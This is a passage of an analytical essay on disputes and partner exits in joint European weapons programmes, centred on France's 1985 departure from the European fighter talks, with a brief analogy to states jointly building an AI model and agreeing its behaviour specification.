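# Requirement disputes and partner exits in joint weapons programmes, and what they suggest for a jointly built AI

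## How states commit to building a weapon together

In a collaborative weapons programme, two or more states share the cost of developing a weapon, and usually of producing it. European governments began doing this in the 1950s. *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe* (Heuninckx, 2008) cites a count of 59 such programmes in Europe between the Second World War and the end of the twentieth century, including 24 for aircraft or helicopters and 16 for missiles. The best-known programmes are for fighters. Britain, Germany and Italy built the Tornado together, and the same three countries built the Eurofighter Typhoon with Spain. The United States led the F-35 programme, and Britain and other allies contributed money to the aircraft's development.

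The partners have to agree what the weapon must do, who leads the design and who may change it afterwards. They have often failed to agree, and some have left, as France left the Eurofighter project in 1985. This record is now also relevant to proposals for states to build an advanced AI system jointly, because the partners would have to settle the same three things.

### Phases and signatures

A joint aircraft programme usually begins with a staff target, the document in which the air forces set out their joint requirement. A requirement is an agreed statement of what the finished system must achieve, such as a weight limit or an engine thrust. In the feasibility study that follows, officials and engineers work out whether industry could meet the target at an acceptable price. During project definition, they use the findings to write a specification with costs and a division of the work.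 Then come development (the detailed design and the prototypes), production, and decades of support, which can account for half of the weapon's lifetime cost.

Governments rarely commit to a whole weapons programme at once. Each phase normally has its own memorandum of understanding (MoU), an agreement between the governments that sets the shares, payments and terms of leaving for that phase. *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), a report by the National Audit Office, the British government's spending auditor, describes how little one MoU can commit a state to. In January 2001 Britain signed an MoU with the United States for the Joint Strike Fighter, later the F-35, that covered only engineering and manufacturing development. Production and support needed further MoUs, which British ministers did not expect to consider until about 2005. Even for development,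 Britain owed nothing until the Americans had placed the contracts.

So each new phase gives partners a chance to leave or to stall. On seven programmes with British participation, the National Audit Office counted a total of 110 months of delay while partners decided on the next phase or found the money for it. Some of Britain's partners complained that the British treated the early phases as a way to explore options, without promising to go further. The auditors responded that every country has to start from its own analysis, and that Britain had also suffered when others declined to continue.

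Partners have much to settle before they first sign an agreement. *NATO Armaments Cooperation* (Sancho Gonzalez, 1990), a thesis on the Eurofighter's early years, lists eight matters they must resolve, only one of which is the military requirement. Most of the others concern jobs, exports, the allocation of work and the difference in size between the partners. Agreeing on the requirement is still slow. The Eurofighter partners took a year from the start of the feasibility studies to agree how the aircraft should perform, and three more to decide which parts could draw on existing designs. The partners in a NATO frigate and those in a short-range air-to-air missile set aside no time for the detailed stage, and both collaborations collapsed when fundamental differences emerged.

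### Who decides

Most of the people who write the requirement cannot end the programme. Ritchie (2025), in *Eurofighter Typhoon*, an official history from the Royal Air Force's historical branch, describes the chain of authority in the talks that began in 1983. Colonels from the air forces worked on the details and generals settled policy. The generals ranked below the national armaments directors, the senior procurement official of each country, who in turn ranked below ministers. The ministers often had to step in. The aircraft companies also had their own designs to promote. In Britain, the heads of the army and navy complained that the project had skipped the usual committees, partly under pressure from what they called "the industrial lobby". Around 2000, any commitment above roughly £17 million also needed parliamentary approval in Germany and Italy, and the US Congress votes on programme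 funding every year.

Once a programme is running, a joint agency usually manages it for the partners, but has little power of its own. Heuninckx writes that national administrations have been unwilling to delegate decisions and prefer to direct the agency closely. In the first years of Eurofighter development, some 50 committees were arranged in four levels, and each level sought consensus. The Eurofighter was an extreme case of a common arrangement. Of the 44 British collaborative programmes for which the National Audit Office had data, 34 required unanimity on the steering committee. Because any partner can then block a change, a government that wants one can do little except trade favours or threaten to leave.

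### Why states share the cost

States build weapons together for several reasons, including common equipment, alliance politics and work for their own industries. Heuninckx thinks the most important is that most European states could otherwise get complex weapons only by buying American ones. Only a joint programme gives them a say in the design of something as expensive as a fighter at a price they can afford. Fighters have become much more expensive. Hartley's *The Economics of Smart Defense* puts the unit cost of the Hunter, a British fighter, at £4.6 million in 1955 and that of the Typhoon at £72 million, both in 2012 prices. Countries that share a design split one research and development bill, and their combined orders allow a longer production run.

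Sharing also makes the whole programme more expensive, because the partners duplicate management, negotiate constantly and split the work for political reasons. Defence economists use a rule of thumb that joint development by *n* partners costs about √*n* times what one country would pay to develop the weapon alone. If the partners split the bill equally, each pays √*n*/*n*, or 1/√*n*, of the cost of developing it alone. The table takes the cost of a national programme as 1.00 and compares the rule with the British defence ministry's estimates when it approved five programmes, which the National Audit Office compiled.

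| Partners | Joint cost by the rule | Each partner pays | British estimates of joint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.41 (TRACER armoured vehicle), 1.43 (Merlin helicopter) |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1.61 (Tornado), 1.79 (Common New Generation Frigate) |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.96 (Eurofighter) |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.45 | – |

Suppose five states begin a fighter together and one leaves to build its own. If building alone costs 1.00, each of the four that stay now pays 0.50 instead of 0.45, a rise of about 12 per cent, while the leaver's cost more than doubles, from 0.45 to 1.00. On these numbers, the remaining partners can afford to let a difficult member go, and that member has good reason to hesitate before leaving. If there are only two partners and both carry on alone after a split, each one's cost rises from 0.71 to 1.00, so neither can threaten to leave without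 facing the same increase itself.

The rule matches the British estimates to within about 7 per cent in every case, but there are only five cases, and the estimates are forecasts rather than final costs. Once governments choose the joint programme, nobody builds the national one, so the comparison can't be properly tested. The auditors conceded that they could not establish how reliable the estimates for the rejected options were. The TRACER figure equals the square root of two to three digits, and the ministry's estimators may have used the rule to produce it, in which case the match is not evidence for the rule.

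Other estimates also suggest that going alone costs more, but they do not settle how much more. Michael Heseltine, the British defence secretary who pushed for a European fighter in 1983, argued more than once that going alone would cost 15 to 20 per cent more, far less than the doubling that the rule implies for a five-nation project. He may have meant the whole programme, including production. Ritchie also notes that Heseltine left out the considerable cost of managing a multinational project, and thinks it is hard to say how much of the promised saving that cost consumed. A British study of 1995 estimated that a purely national alternative to the Joint Strike Fighter would cost 60 to 105 per cent more than taking part in the American programme.

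The evidence on whether collaboration delays programmes is mixed. British project managers reported that their joint programmes had slipped by an average of 28 months, and they blamed collaboration for 11 of those. Hartley and Braddon (2014) found no evidence that more partners meant longer development, though poor data made this hard to test. Both findings can be true if working with any foreign partner causes delay but adding a fourth partner causes little more.

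The rule covers development only. In production, savings should come from volume, and consultants to the National Audit Office estimated that joint programmes achieve about half the economies of scale of national ones. Much of the loss comes from *juste retour*, the practice of giving each country's industry work in exact proportion to what its government pays. That estimate is a quarter of a century old, but more recently CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, blamed *juste retour* and the protection of domestic industry for the fact that joint procurement still often fails to deliver the expected economies. Sharing therefore seems to save each partner a good deal on development and less on production, and the rule's exact exponent seems to be a convention.

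### Leaving, and what it costs

In the five-partner example the leaver builds an equivalent aircraft alone, but it may have better choices. A partner's outside option is whatever it can do if it leaves: build alone, join another programme or buy abroad. The British study of 1995 found that buying the finished Joint Strike Fighter from the United States would be about 4 per cent cheaper than joining the programme. Britain joined anyway and got influence over the design for the extra money. The outside option can therefore be cheaper for a state that cares little about the requirement than for one with unusual needs.

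Exit cost is everything a partner pays or loses by leaving, including penalties (the Eurofighter agreements contained them), continuing obligations and lost access to the product. Some of it may only become clear after the partner has left. Britain pulled out of the forerunner of a Franco-Italian air-defence missile programme in 1993, then found it needed the missile for its own ships and had to pay £160 million towards development and for the rights to use the technology. Ron Smith writes in *Defence Acquisition and Procurement* that when a defence ministry faces a single supplier, bargaining strength depends on what each side would lose if they reached no agreement. The same reasoning applies between partner governments, where the outside option and the exit cost together make up what a partner would gain or lose by leaving.

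Partners have left in five distinct ways, at very different prices.

A state can leave a joint programme most cheaply before it commits, by declining to sign for the next phase. In April 1999 Britain, France and Italy decided not to take their joint frigate, Project Horizon, beyond its design phase. Britain had committed about £100 million, out of an expected £6 billion, and went on to build a destroyer of its own. It lost more from the delay than it did in money. The ships were by then about five years late, almost entirely because of trouble between the partners, and the navy had to keep its old destroyers running in the meantime.

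A state can also leave during development. In 1983 the United States, Britain, France and Germany agreed to develop a guided anti-tank rocket for a launcher they already shared. The United States had been secretly paying for a national alternative, and left in 1992 to pursue it. Germany withdrew the same year for lack of money, Britain in 1993 and France in 1994. The square-root arithmetic does not account for this kind of collapse because it treats all partners as equal, while the largest partner's departure can make the programme no longer worthwhile for the rest. Leaving can also be a mistake. Britain abandoned the Boxer armoured vehicle in 2003 because it wanted heavy protection at under 20 tons, which its German partners said was impossible. Smith records that the Germans were right, and that Britain ordered more than 520 Boxers in 2019.

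Some governments finish development without buying the weapon. Britain decided that it no longer needed the Long Range TRIGAT anti-tank missile but stayed in the development programme at a reduced share, because withdrawing altogether would have cost more. Renegotiating the MoU to suit the British decision set the programme back a year.

A government can partly exit a joint programme by cutting its order while still taking part in decisions. In 1993 Germany reduced its requirement for COBRA, a radar that locates enemy artillery, from 28 systems to 5. Unit production cost rose by 25 per cent, which made the radar unaffordable for every partner. It took 42 months to bring the price back down and secure new national approvals.

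Finally, the other partners, or the dominant one, can expel a member. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 after Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system, and blocked the delivery of more than 100 aircraft to it. Only a state that controls something the others cannot replace can do this.

### A shared AI model

Developers build a large AI model in stages too. The first is a very large training run, in which computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text and other data well. The trained model consists of these weights, so anyone with a copy and enough computers can run and alter it. The next stage is post-training, further training that shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do. Developers often set out the behaviour they want in a behaviour specification, which covers matters such as whose instructions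 take priority and which requests the model should turn down.

If several governments paid for one model, its behaviour specification would be the closest equivalent to a joint requirement. They could easily disagree about whether the model may help to plan military operations, or whose law it should follow when their laws conflict. Whether they would quarrel and leave, as partners in weapons programmes have done, would depend largely on their alternatives and what they would lose by leaving. A government that left with a copy of the weights might give up far less than one that left an aircraft programme halfway through the design.

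## The requirement that could not be agreed: France and the European fighter, 1983 to 1985

In 1983 Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain began to write a joint requirement for a fighter that would enter service in the mid-1990s. The talks broke up in August 1985 and France left. The five countries went on to build two aircraft, the French Rafale and the four-nation Eurofighter Typhoon.

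The usual explanation is that France needed a different aircraft. According to *27 mars 1994 : vol inaugural de l'Eurofighter 2000 Typhoon* (2025), a note from the French military research institute IRSEM, France preferred a lighter fighter that could operate from carriers and use the French M88 engine. In *L'European Fighter Aircraft* (2010), the French historian Yohan Droit writes that the main causes were the partners' failure to harmonise their operational requirements and their difficulty balancing national sovereignty against European cooperation. Ritchie gives the most detailed account of the talks, but he worked from British official records, so much of what he reports about French motives is what British officials believed.

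### Two aircraft already under way

Around 1980, British Aerospace, the German company MBB and Dassault, the French maker of the Mirage fighters, had already worked together on a European Combat Aircraft. They broadly agreed on a twin-engined design with a triangular wing and small foreplanes near the nose, though each also kept working on its own design. The project collapsed in 1981. Ritchie attributes this partly to money and the difficulty of aligning the requirements, and partly to disagreements with France over who should lead and whose engine to use. The same disagreements returned in the 1983 talks.

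After the collapse both camps began work on demonstrators, experimental aircraft that test a design before production. The British one, the EAP, grew out of a project with German and Italian industry. Dassault's was the ACX, later renamed Rafale. The two aircraft first flew within five weeks of each other in the summer of 1986. Keith Hayward, who used British official papers for his article in The Aviation Historian, found that the West German government pressed MBB to withdraw from the EAP to keep a balance between the French and the British.

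France therefore came to the new talks with an alternative the others lacked. French officials already expected the ACX to lead to an operational aircraft. The British air staff learnt in January 1983 that they were unlikely to get a new fighter unless other countries helped to design and build it.

### One number for the whole aircraft

Officers from the five air forces met in Paris on 29 April 1983. They readily agreed that they needed a new fighter, that it should use short runways and perform well in more than one role, and that two engines were generally preferable. Agreeing on figures was harder. In October the French officer told the others that he could neither draft nor sign an agreement, and in early November the French delegation again arrived without authority to negotiate. The other four air forces put air combat and air defence first, while the French wanted more emphasis on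 ground attack and possibly an aircraft that could fly from carriers. The four also wanted at least 7 tons of thrust from each engine, but the French regarded 7 tons as the maximum.

At the next meeting, in London in mid-November, the French delegation made four long telephone calls to Paris, sat up into the early hours and returned the next day ready to compromise. The meeting produced an outline staff target, which the five air chiefs ratified in December. It recorded the differences over role and thrust but did not settle them. The German and Italian generals said that four nations could have done the job in less than half the time.

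In July 1984 the five defence ministers met in Madrid to launch a feasibility study. To limit the aircraft's cost, they set a limit of 9.5 tonnes on its empty weight, which is roughly what it weighs without fuel, weapons or crew. Heseltine, the British minister, later told Margaret Thatcher that he and his French counterpart, Charles Hernu, had settled on this figure as a compromise between the roughly 10.5 tonnes that British military advisers thought necessary and the 8.5 tonnes that the French initially favoured.

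Historians give different figures for the aircraft weight each country first wanted. *Eurofighter 2000* (Voß and Brzoska, 1996) gives 8.5 tonnes for Germany, 9 for France and 11 for Britain, while Hayward, in *The Aviation Historian*, describes a British concept of 12 tonnes. The two sources may use different dates or definitions of weight. Heseltine's figures are probably the most reliable for Madrid, because they come from a letter he wrote at the time about a bargain he had struck himself. In every account, Britain wanted the heaviest aircraft and Germany a lighter one.

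A fighter's weight affects how well it turns. A fighter turns by banking and letting its wing pull it round. At a given speed and height, the most lift the wing can produce is proportional to its area, so the tightest turn the aircraft can make, measured in multiples of gravity, is proportional to its wing area divided by its weight. Turning also creates drag, which grows roughly with the square of the lift, divided by the wing area. If the engines cannot overcome this drag, the aircraft slows down as it turns. A heavier fighter therefore needs a larger wing and more thrust to turn as well as a lighter one. But larger wings and engines add weight, and larger engines usually burn more fuel, which the aircraft also has to carry. If the weight is fixed first, the designers have to give up equipment, fuel or agility to stay within it.

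The companies' designs of July 1985 show the trade-off. For engines of about 91 kilonewtons (kN) of thrust, each enough to hold up a little over 9 tonnes, the four non-French companies proposed a wing of 51 square metres and Dassault one of 46.3. At equal weight and with equally efficient wings, Dassault's would give about 9 per cent less lift, and a senior British official told Heseltine that the French designs would turn less well. When the designers assumed 90 kN instead, both camps enlarged their wings by about a square metre, presumably to recover some of the lost turning performance.

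The ministers used weight as a stand-in for price, since a heavier fighter usually has more engine, structure and electronics. British officials later conceded in a brief that weight was in some ways an unsatisfactory measure, and that what mattered was the sophistication, and so the cost, it represented. The partners also interpreted the 9.5-tonne figure differently. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain expected the aircraft to gain a quarter of a tonne during development, while France regarded the figure as a rigid limit.

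### Two agreements that did not fit together

On 11 October 1984 the five air chiefs signed the full staff target in Rome. The British had wanted a fighter near the most agile end of the range allowed by the outline target, but accepted one near the least agile end to get France to sign. Within three weeks industry had completed an interim feasibility study, which found that no 9.5-tonne aircraft could deliver the performance the air chiefs had just agreed. British procurement officials thought that an aircraft held strictly to that weight would probably be no better than the American F-18, which was already in service.

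The ministers had fixed the weight and the air chiefs had fixed the performance, but the two requirements could not both be met. France wanted to keep the weight, while the other air forces wanted to keep the performance. However, the German defence minister, Manfred Wörner, who worried about cost, was still defending 9.5 tonnes the following May. The table gives the two sides' figures at an armaments directors' meeting in November 1984, the last French figures before the break, and the terms agreed in Turin in August 1985.

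| | France, November 1984 | Other four, November 1984 | France, June and July 1985 | Turin agreement, August 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty weight (tonnes) | 9.5, a rigid limit | 9.5, open to increase | 9.5, plus 0.25 in reserve | 9.75 |
| Thrust per engine (kN) | 80–82 | 90 | 87 | 90 |
| Wing area (square metres) | 47.5 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Engine bay that fits several makers' engines | No | Yes | – | – |

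The ministers met again in The Hague ten days after the November meeting but could not choose. They asked industry to study variations on the 9.5-tonne aircraft, and the armaments directors then set these at 9.25, 9.5 and 9.75 tonnes.

### What the figures stood for

Five governments spent most of a year arguing over a difference of a quarter of a tonne. Heseltine wrote in a draft paper that he found it hard to believe such a difference should be decisive. An air marshal replied that the real difference in service would be nearer three quarters of a tonne, and that the aircraft's operational value depended on it. Each side also had reasons for its figures that had little to do with how well the aircraft would fight.

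The partners disagreed first about what the fighter was for. The RAF had no agile fighter of its own and expected to face new Soviet ones over long distances. According to Voß and Brzoska, it argued for a heavier aircraft because the expected battlefield in central Europe was far away and it might also have to operate overseas. France wanted one type to replace seven, including carrier aircraft and nuclear bombers, according to *Rafale* on the reference site GlobalSecurity. A French fighter had to attack ground targets well and be small enough to operate from a ship.

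The figures also affected exports. French aircraft factories depended on foreign orders, and a lighter fighter would be cheaper and, the French believed, easier to sell. British arms-sales officials warned that a smaller aircraft would sell less well. They also worried that while the talks dragged on, Dassault could keep selling the Mirage 2000 without a new European competitor.

The thrust requirement almost determined which company would build the engine. Snecma, the French engine company, was developing the M88 for the ACX, and France's lower thrust figures suited that engine. Rolls-Royce argued for 93 kN, with room to grow to 100 kN, so that its engine could compete with one from General Electric. Britain also hoped to put the new engine into its Tornado interceptors later, which would need the more powerful version. Britain and its allies asked for an engine bay that would accept a Rolls-Royce,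 General Electric or new engine, but France refused. A standard bay would have made it much easier for the partners to choose an engine other than Snecma's, though the British records do not give this as France's reason.

In spring 1985 the French delegation revived the carrier requirement. It told the others that the catapult, arrestor gear, deck and lift of the carrier *Foch* limited the aircraft to less than 9.75 tonnes in service, with 49 square metres of wing and 82 kN of thrust. The other armaments directors objected that the French navy had not signed the staff target and that industry had orders to ignore naval needs. By June Dassault was treating the naval version as an integral part of the programme. The other four companies complained to their ministers that nobody had given them a clear specification for it.

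### Leadership, headquarters and the 46 per cent

By February 1985 the five companies had produced two designs, one from Dassault and one from the other four. Dassault had refused to discuss technical matters with the others. At a meeting in March, Britain and Germany proposed that each government instruct its company to cooperate, but the French armaments director declined to instruct Dassault. In April Dassault told Wörner that it should lead the project, and that French regulations prevented it from sharing technical information until the governments had signed memoranda of understanding firmly committing them to the project. Neither Wörner nor Heseltine believed that such regulations existed.

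Design leadership is the authority to make the final technical decisions and choose suppliers. In June France proposed that a "joint design office" in Paris, under a French technical director, should integrate the aircraft. It offered Britain leadership of one of the industrial consortia. Heseltine told Thatcher that this would amount to French domination. The French also had some reason to suspect Britain. In May a British cabinet committee had told its negotiators to make every effort to secure leadership of the engine for Rolls-Royce, to keep France from leading on the airframe, and to press for a headquarters in Britain. It gave these instructions a few months after Heseltine and Hernu had agreed that there could be "no winners and no losers" in airframe, engine or equipment.

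*New Wings for Europe* (Venditti 2019), an archive-based thesis on the fighter and the Ariane rocket, finds that France repeatedly made proposals and took the lead, but was also nationalist and often an unreliable partner. This gives the British view some support from a source outside Britain, but it is a judgement on French behaviour across several projects and does not settle who was at fault in 1985.

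The press often makes a more specific charge against France. EurAsian Times' *France Is An Unreliable Partner?* says France demanded 46 per cent of the work, leaving 54 per cent for the other four countries. The British documents from the final weeks contain no such demand. On 18 June 1985 Heseltine reported some movement towards development shares of 24.5 per cent each for Britain, France and Germany, 16.5 per cent for Italy and 10 per cent for Spain. France had asked for more because it would also buy aircraft for its navy, but it did not rule out accounting for those aircraft later, in the production shares. On 23 July a French official reopened the question of the 24.5 per cent share.

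Heseltine was giving the prime minister a list of the French demands he found unacceptable, and he had every reason to include any claim to nearly half the programme. Somebody may have made such a claim at another stage or in an unrecorded conversation. On this evidence, France wanted somewhat more than an equal share, and the figure of 46 per cent is unsupported.

### Why nobody simply went ahead

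In November 1984 British arms-sales officials noted that, if the talks failed, only France could realistically build a fighter alone. They preferred an all-British aircraft to any further compromise, but it would probably have cost too much. (In 1988 the defence ministry estimated that a national design, the P120, would cost £2.75 billion in research and development, against £1.8 billion for Britain's share of developing the joint fighter.) Delay therefore hurt Britain more than France. The RAF's old Phantoms were approaching retirement, and British Aerospace was running out of Tornado work. France could meanwhile sell more Mirages and bring the ACX closer to completion. In March 1985 the British ambassador in Paris reported that the French were using the time this way, and that they hoped to win over Germany first, with Italy and Spain likely to follow.

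Britain could not call France's bluff without Germany, and the German government had insisted from the beginning that France should take part. Chancellor Helmut Kohl regarded President Mitterrand as his most important partner in Europe. The German air force and the German companies preferred the four-nation design, but they could not decide the matter. Germany also wanted to keep the cost down. When the ministers met in Rome on 16 May 1985, Wörner held to 9.5 tonnes, the Italians and Spaniards wavered, and only Heseltine defended 9.75.

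Over the next month, Wörner's air staff and technical experts persuaded him that 9.5 tonnes would severely limit the aircraft. He accepted 9.75, which brought Italy back too. The ministers met again in London on 17 and 18 June and considered 16 combinations of weight, wing and thrust, but still could not agree with France. Wörner was reluctant to force a break. The ministers gave industry until 15 July to find a common solution, and agreed wording that implied that the countries that could agree would go ahead if industry failed.

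France used the remaining weeks to ask for more study. Heseltine had invited the five air forces to try different combinations of wing and thrust in British simulations. The French air chief replied that the meeting should also discuss adjustments to the staff target, and Dassault proposed nine more months of feasibility work before a nine-month definition phase. Ritchie considers the French reply disingenuous but accepts that the French had a fair question about the simulations, since the RAF had been running them on British Aerospace's equipment.

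On 23 July, after the deadline had passed, German officials tried once more, proposing 9.75 tonnes, 90 kN and 50 square metres, with a headquarters in Munich and a quarter of the development work each for Britain, France and Germany. The French answered with 87 kN and 49 square metres. Wörner flew to Paris to see Mitterrand. He and Heseltine had privately agreed they could go as low as 89 kN and 49.5 square metres if that would bring France in, but the ministerial meeting where they would have negotiated on this basis never took place.

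The armaments directors met in Turin on 1 August instead and argued into the early hours. Britain, Germany and Italy then signed an agreement on the German figures of 9.75 tonnes, 90 kN and 50 square metres. They divided the work 38, 38 and 24 per cent and gave France and Spain until 15 August to join. Spain obtained an extension and signed in September, but according to Voß and Brzoska, only after the other three had guaranteed it work in line with its payments and protection against runaway costs.

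France let the deadline pass. Histories usually describe this as a French withdrawal, which IRSEM dates to July and Droit to 1 August, but it would be as accurate to say that three countries went ahead without France. France owed no penalty and had no development contract to break, because the partners did not sign their first memorandum of understanding until October 1986.

Some French leaders regretted the outcome. On the day of the Turin meeting, the French prime minister told Thatcher that Mitterrand strongly favoured the European fighter but that France's "technicians" did not. In October Mitterrand proposed that each side's industry should take part in the other's aircraft. The four partners asked for details but received very few, and the idea lapsed after the French elections of 1986.

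### Did the requirement cause the split?

France's behaviour after 1985 is good evidence that its requirement was genuine, because it would have had no reason to build a lighter aircraft if it had asked for one only as a pretext. According to GlobalSecurity's *Rafale*, Dassault had sized the demonstrator to meet the European requirement. Once France was alone, the company made the production aircraft smaller and roughly 900 kilograms lighter. The naval version flew in December 1991 and later went to sea on the *Foch*, the carrier whose limits the French had quoted in 1985. Each side built something close to what it had asked for. The Typhoon has engines of 90 kN and a wing of 51.2 square metres. The Rafale's wing is 45.7 square metres, close to Dassault's figure of July 1985, and its engines give about 75 kN, even less than France had requested.

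The carrier requirement is a more doubtful cause. France did need a new naval fighter, but the French navy would have preferred to buy the American F/A-18, and the government continued with a naval Rafale anyway. So the requirement served French industry as well as the fleet. France also left the requirement out of the staff target it signed in 1984 and pressed for it only when the talks were already failing.

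The history of the weight limit is harder to reconcile with a split over requirements. In January 1986, five months after Turin, the four remaining companies reported that the aircraft would weigh 9.905 tonnes with the national equipment already planned, and would need another 612 kilograms to meet the air forces' full requirement. The total of 10.517 tonnes was about three quarters of a tonne above the agreed limit and almost exactly the weight British officers had wanted before Madrid.

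The British had expected this. In March 1985 the officer responsible for the RAF's equipment requirements calculated that the version Britain favoured would weigh about 10.65 tonnes in service, but advised that this figure "need not be agreed internationally", because each country could add its own equipment to a common 9.75-tonne design. He also noted that Dassault's design allowed 250 kilograms for growth and that the other companies' designs made no such allowance. France's partners were defending a limit that some of their own experts did not believe in, and the French had been more realistic about allowing for growth, if only on that point. But the French had the same problem. The air force Rafale weighs about 9.9 tonnes empty and the naval one about 10.6, though published empty weights may not use exactly the definition of 1985.

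The extra weight revived the old argument between Britain and Germany. The Germans regarded 9.75 tonnes as a maximum, and their armaments director warned that the programme might become unacceptable to his government if industry exceeded it. The British cared more about performance. They argued until July 1987, when the Germans accepted up to 10 tonnes, and in 1988 the partners wrote that maximum into the contract, along with a list of features that might exceed it. The dispute was about weight, as in 1985, and the gap was about as large, but the programme survived. Germany had no national fighter to build instead, and no German company was refusing to work on the joint design.

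France had also completed earlier joint aircraft despite such differences. Bonnet (2007), introducing *Un demi-siècle d'aéronautique en France*, a history by French armament engineers, recalls that requirements diverged on two attack and training aircraft, the Jaguar, built with Britain, and the Alphajet, built with Germany. Even on the Transall transport, which began from a single definition, the partners interpreted that definition differently when they came to the details.

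By late July 1985 the official positions were only 3 kN and one square metre apart, or about 3 and 2 per cent, and Britain and Germany were prepared to close part of the gap. A requirement dispute that small seems unlikely to end a programme by itself. This one did because France had a fighter of its own to fall back on, and because its main aircraft company would not share its work unless it led. The different requirement explains why the Rafale appealed to the French air force, and it gave French officials a military reason for a choice that also suited Dassault and Snecma. Ritchie likewise blames a combination of the wide differences between the air forces' requirements, the rivalry between the manufacturers and France's determination to dominate. The British records cannot show which of these mattered most in Paris.

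### Rafale and Typhoon since 1985

Jacques Chirac's government approved development of the Rafale in February 1987, and the French navy accepted its first two Rafales in December 2000. The four-nation fighter, the Typhoon, started more slowly. The partners did not begin full development until 1988 or choose a radar until 1990, and Germany nearly withdrew in 1992. The Typhoon entered service in 2003, four and a half years late.

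| | Rafale | Typhoon |
|---|---|---|
| Empty weight (tonnes) | about 9.9 (air force), 10.6 (navy) | about 11 |
| First accepted for service | 2000 | 2003 |
| Total orders | 533 (end of 2025) | 769 (June 2026) |
| Orders from the countries that developed it | 234 | about 600 |
| Export orders | 299 | about 170 |

France has exported more Rafales than the four Typhoon partners together have exported Typhoons, but the Rafale's first foreign order, from Egypt, came only in 2015. That was 28 years after Chirac's approval, and French taxpayers funded the programme in the meantime. Later buyers include India, Qatar, Greece, Indonesia, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. The Typhoon's first foreign buyer was Austria, in 2003, followed by Saudi Arabia, Oman, Kuwait, Qatar and Turkey.

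Heseltine had predicted that a single European fighter would start with 800 to 1,000 orders from the five partners and might win nearly as many abroad. The five countries have ordered about 830 of the two fighters built instead, but exports have reached only about 470. Nobody can say how many a single fighter would have sold. It would not have had to compete with another European aircraft in Qatar, which bought both, but five governments would have had to agree on each sale.

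The estimated cost per aircraft was, surprisingly, nearly the same for the British Typhoon and the French Rafale at the exchange rates of the time. In 1988 British ministers expected to pay £6.55 billion to develop and produce 200 Typhoons. By 2011 British auditors expected development, production and upgrades to cost £22.9 billion for 160 aircraft, or about £143 million each. Inflation accounts for a good part of the rise. In 2013 French senators put the total cost of the Rafale to the state at €45.9 billion for a planned 286 aircraft, or about €160 million each.

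By the square-root rule, a country that develops a fighter alone should pay about twice as much for development as each of four partners. The two totals combine development with production, so France may well have paid that much. But it planned to spread the expense over far more aircraft than Britain, which had cut its order from 250, and it had one assembly line, while the Typhoon partners have four. The totals suggest that France paid less for its independence, relative to Britain, than the rule alone would imply. They cannot show that cooperation saved nothing, because they use different price bases and cover different upgrades.

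Ritchie concludes that neither side really won. In his view, the Typhoon programme probably benefited from France's departure, because it would have been even harder to manage with five countries, and a partner of France's size would have done much more damage by leaving later. France got a simpler programme and the aircraft it wanted, but paid far more than it had expected. It tried to get Spain to share the cost in 1987 and 1988, without success. Three decades later France started another joint fighter programme with Germany, which collapsed in 2026 after a long dispute over who should lead it.

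## Who leads and who gets the work: the stakes behind requirement disputes

In 1985 Dassault would not share its designs unless it led the project, and the choice of thrust would largely decide which company built the engine. Governments fight over leadership and thrust because a joint programme gives each of them work and knowledge as well as an aircraft.

Work-share is the portion of design or production work that goes to each country's industry. Under fair return (*juste retour*), a government that pays a third of the cost gets a third of the work for its companies. The partners can apply this rule to the whole programme, to each phase or even to each major component. The smaller the unit they apply it to, the more often companies from several countries have to build the same part together. Design leadership is much harder to divide, because either one company has the final say or several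 share it and have to agree.

### What the work is worth

Jobs are the most visible benefit, and production provides most of them. Design work employs fewer people, but it preserves a skill that a country can lose between one fighter and the next. The French government approved development of the Rafale in 1987 and, according to *Successeur du Rafale* (Lausson, 2026), plans to start developing the production version of its successor in 2029. By then, hardly anyone who worked on the original design will still be in the job. Between fighters, companies keep their design teams going with upgrades and prototypes, if there are any. According to *From Fighter to Cloud* (Tran, 2026), the CGT trade union reported in February 2026 that Dassault had stopped recruiting for its design office because several projects were in doubt.

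Work-share also affects exports. A company that makes an essential part earns money on every aircraft sold abroad, and its government can usually block a sale by refusing to let the part be exported.

Design skill also determines what a state can do if the next negotiation fails. France could do without the other four countries in 1985 because its own companies could build a complete aircraft and its engines. A government that accepts plenty of production work but none of the difficult design gets the jobs, but it will need a partner again for its next programme.

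### Four countries and one computer

In 1995 the National Audit Office examined the Eurofighter and found a good example of how fair return can complicate the development of a component. The aircraft is deliberately unstable in flight to make it more agile, and a pilot could not keep it steady without a computer constantly adjusting the control surfaces. The four partner countries divided the computer's very complex software among themselves. *Eurofighter crash-lands in audit* (Brown, 1995) reported that when the British company GEC Marconi Avionics put the four parts together, they did not work properly and had to be sent back. GEC Marconi could test the computers only as separate units, because the only test bed that could run them together was at the German company DASA. Two companies in different countries were also developing the electronic boards for a single assembly that senses the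 movements of the pilot's stick.

The auditors found that development was three years late and had cost £662 million, or 23 per cent, more than planned. Britain would have to spend a further £104 million to keep old Jaguars and Tornados in service. Barrie reported in Flight International that Britain's bill for the whole programme had reached £14.9 billion, £2.2 billion over budget. The auditors named work-sharing as the main cause of the delay, but it is less clear how much of the extra cost it explains.

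GEC Marconi believed it could have saved a third of the cost by bidding for the work alone. That would make the shared version one and a half times as expensive as a national one, less than the doubling the square-root rule gives for four partners. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the estimate covers one contractor's work rather than a whole aircraft.

The auditors also criticised the management as "cumbersome and bureaucratic". The joint company, Eurofighter, could not impose its authority because nobody was sure who answered to whom. The auditors recommended that a single company from one country should lead future joint programmes. This advice is sensible if the aim is to get a working aircraft at the lowest price. But the figures don't include the value of what each country's engineers learnt from their part of the software, and a government that hopes to build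 its own fighter one day may be willing to pay for that.

### FCAS: from halves to thirds

France and Germany tried to combine a single leader with equal shares in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched in 2017. Its main element was a crewed stealth fighter, due to replace the Rafale and the Typhoon from about 2040. The fighter would fly with drones and exchange data through a secure network called the combat cloud. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) puts the cost of the whole system at €100 billion.

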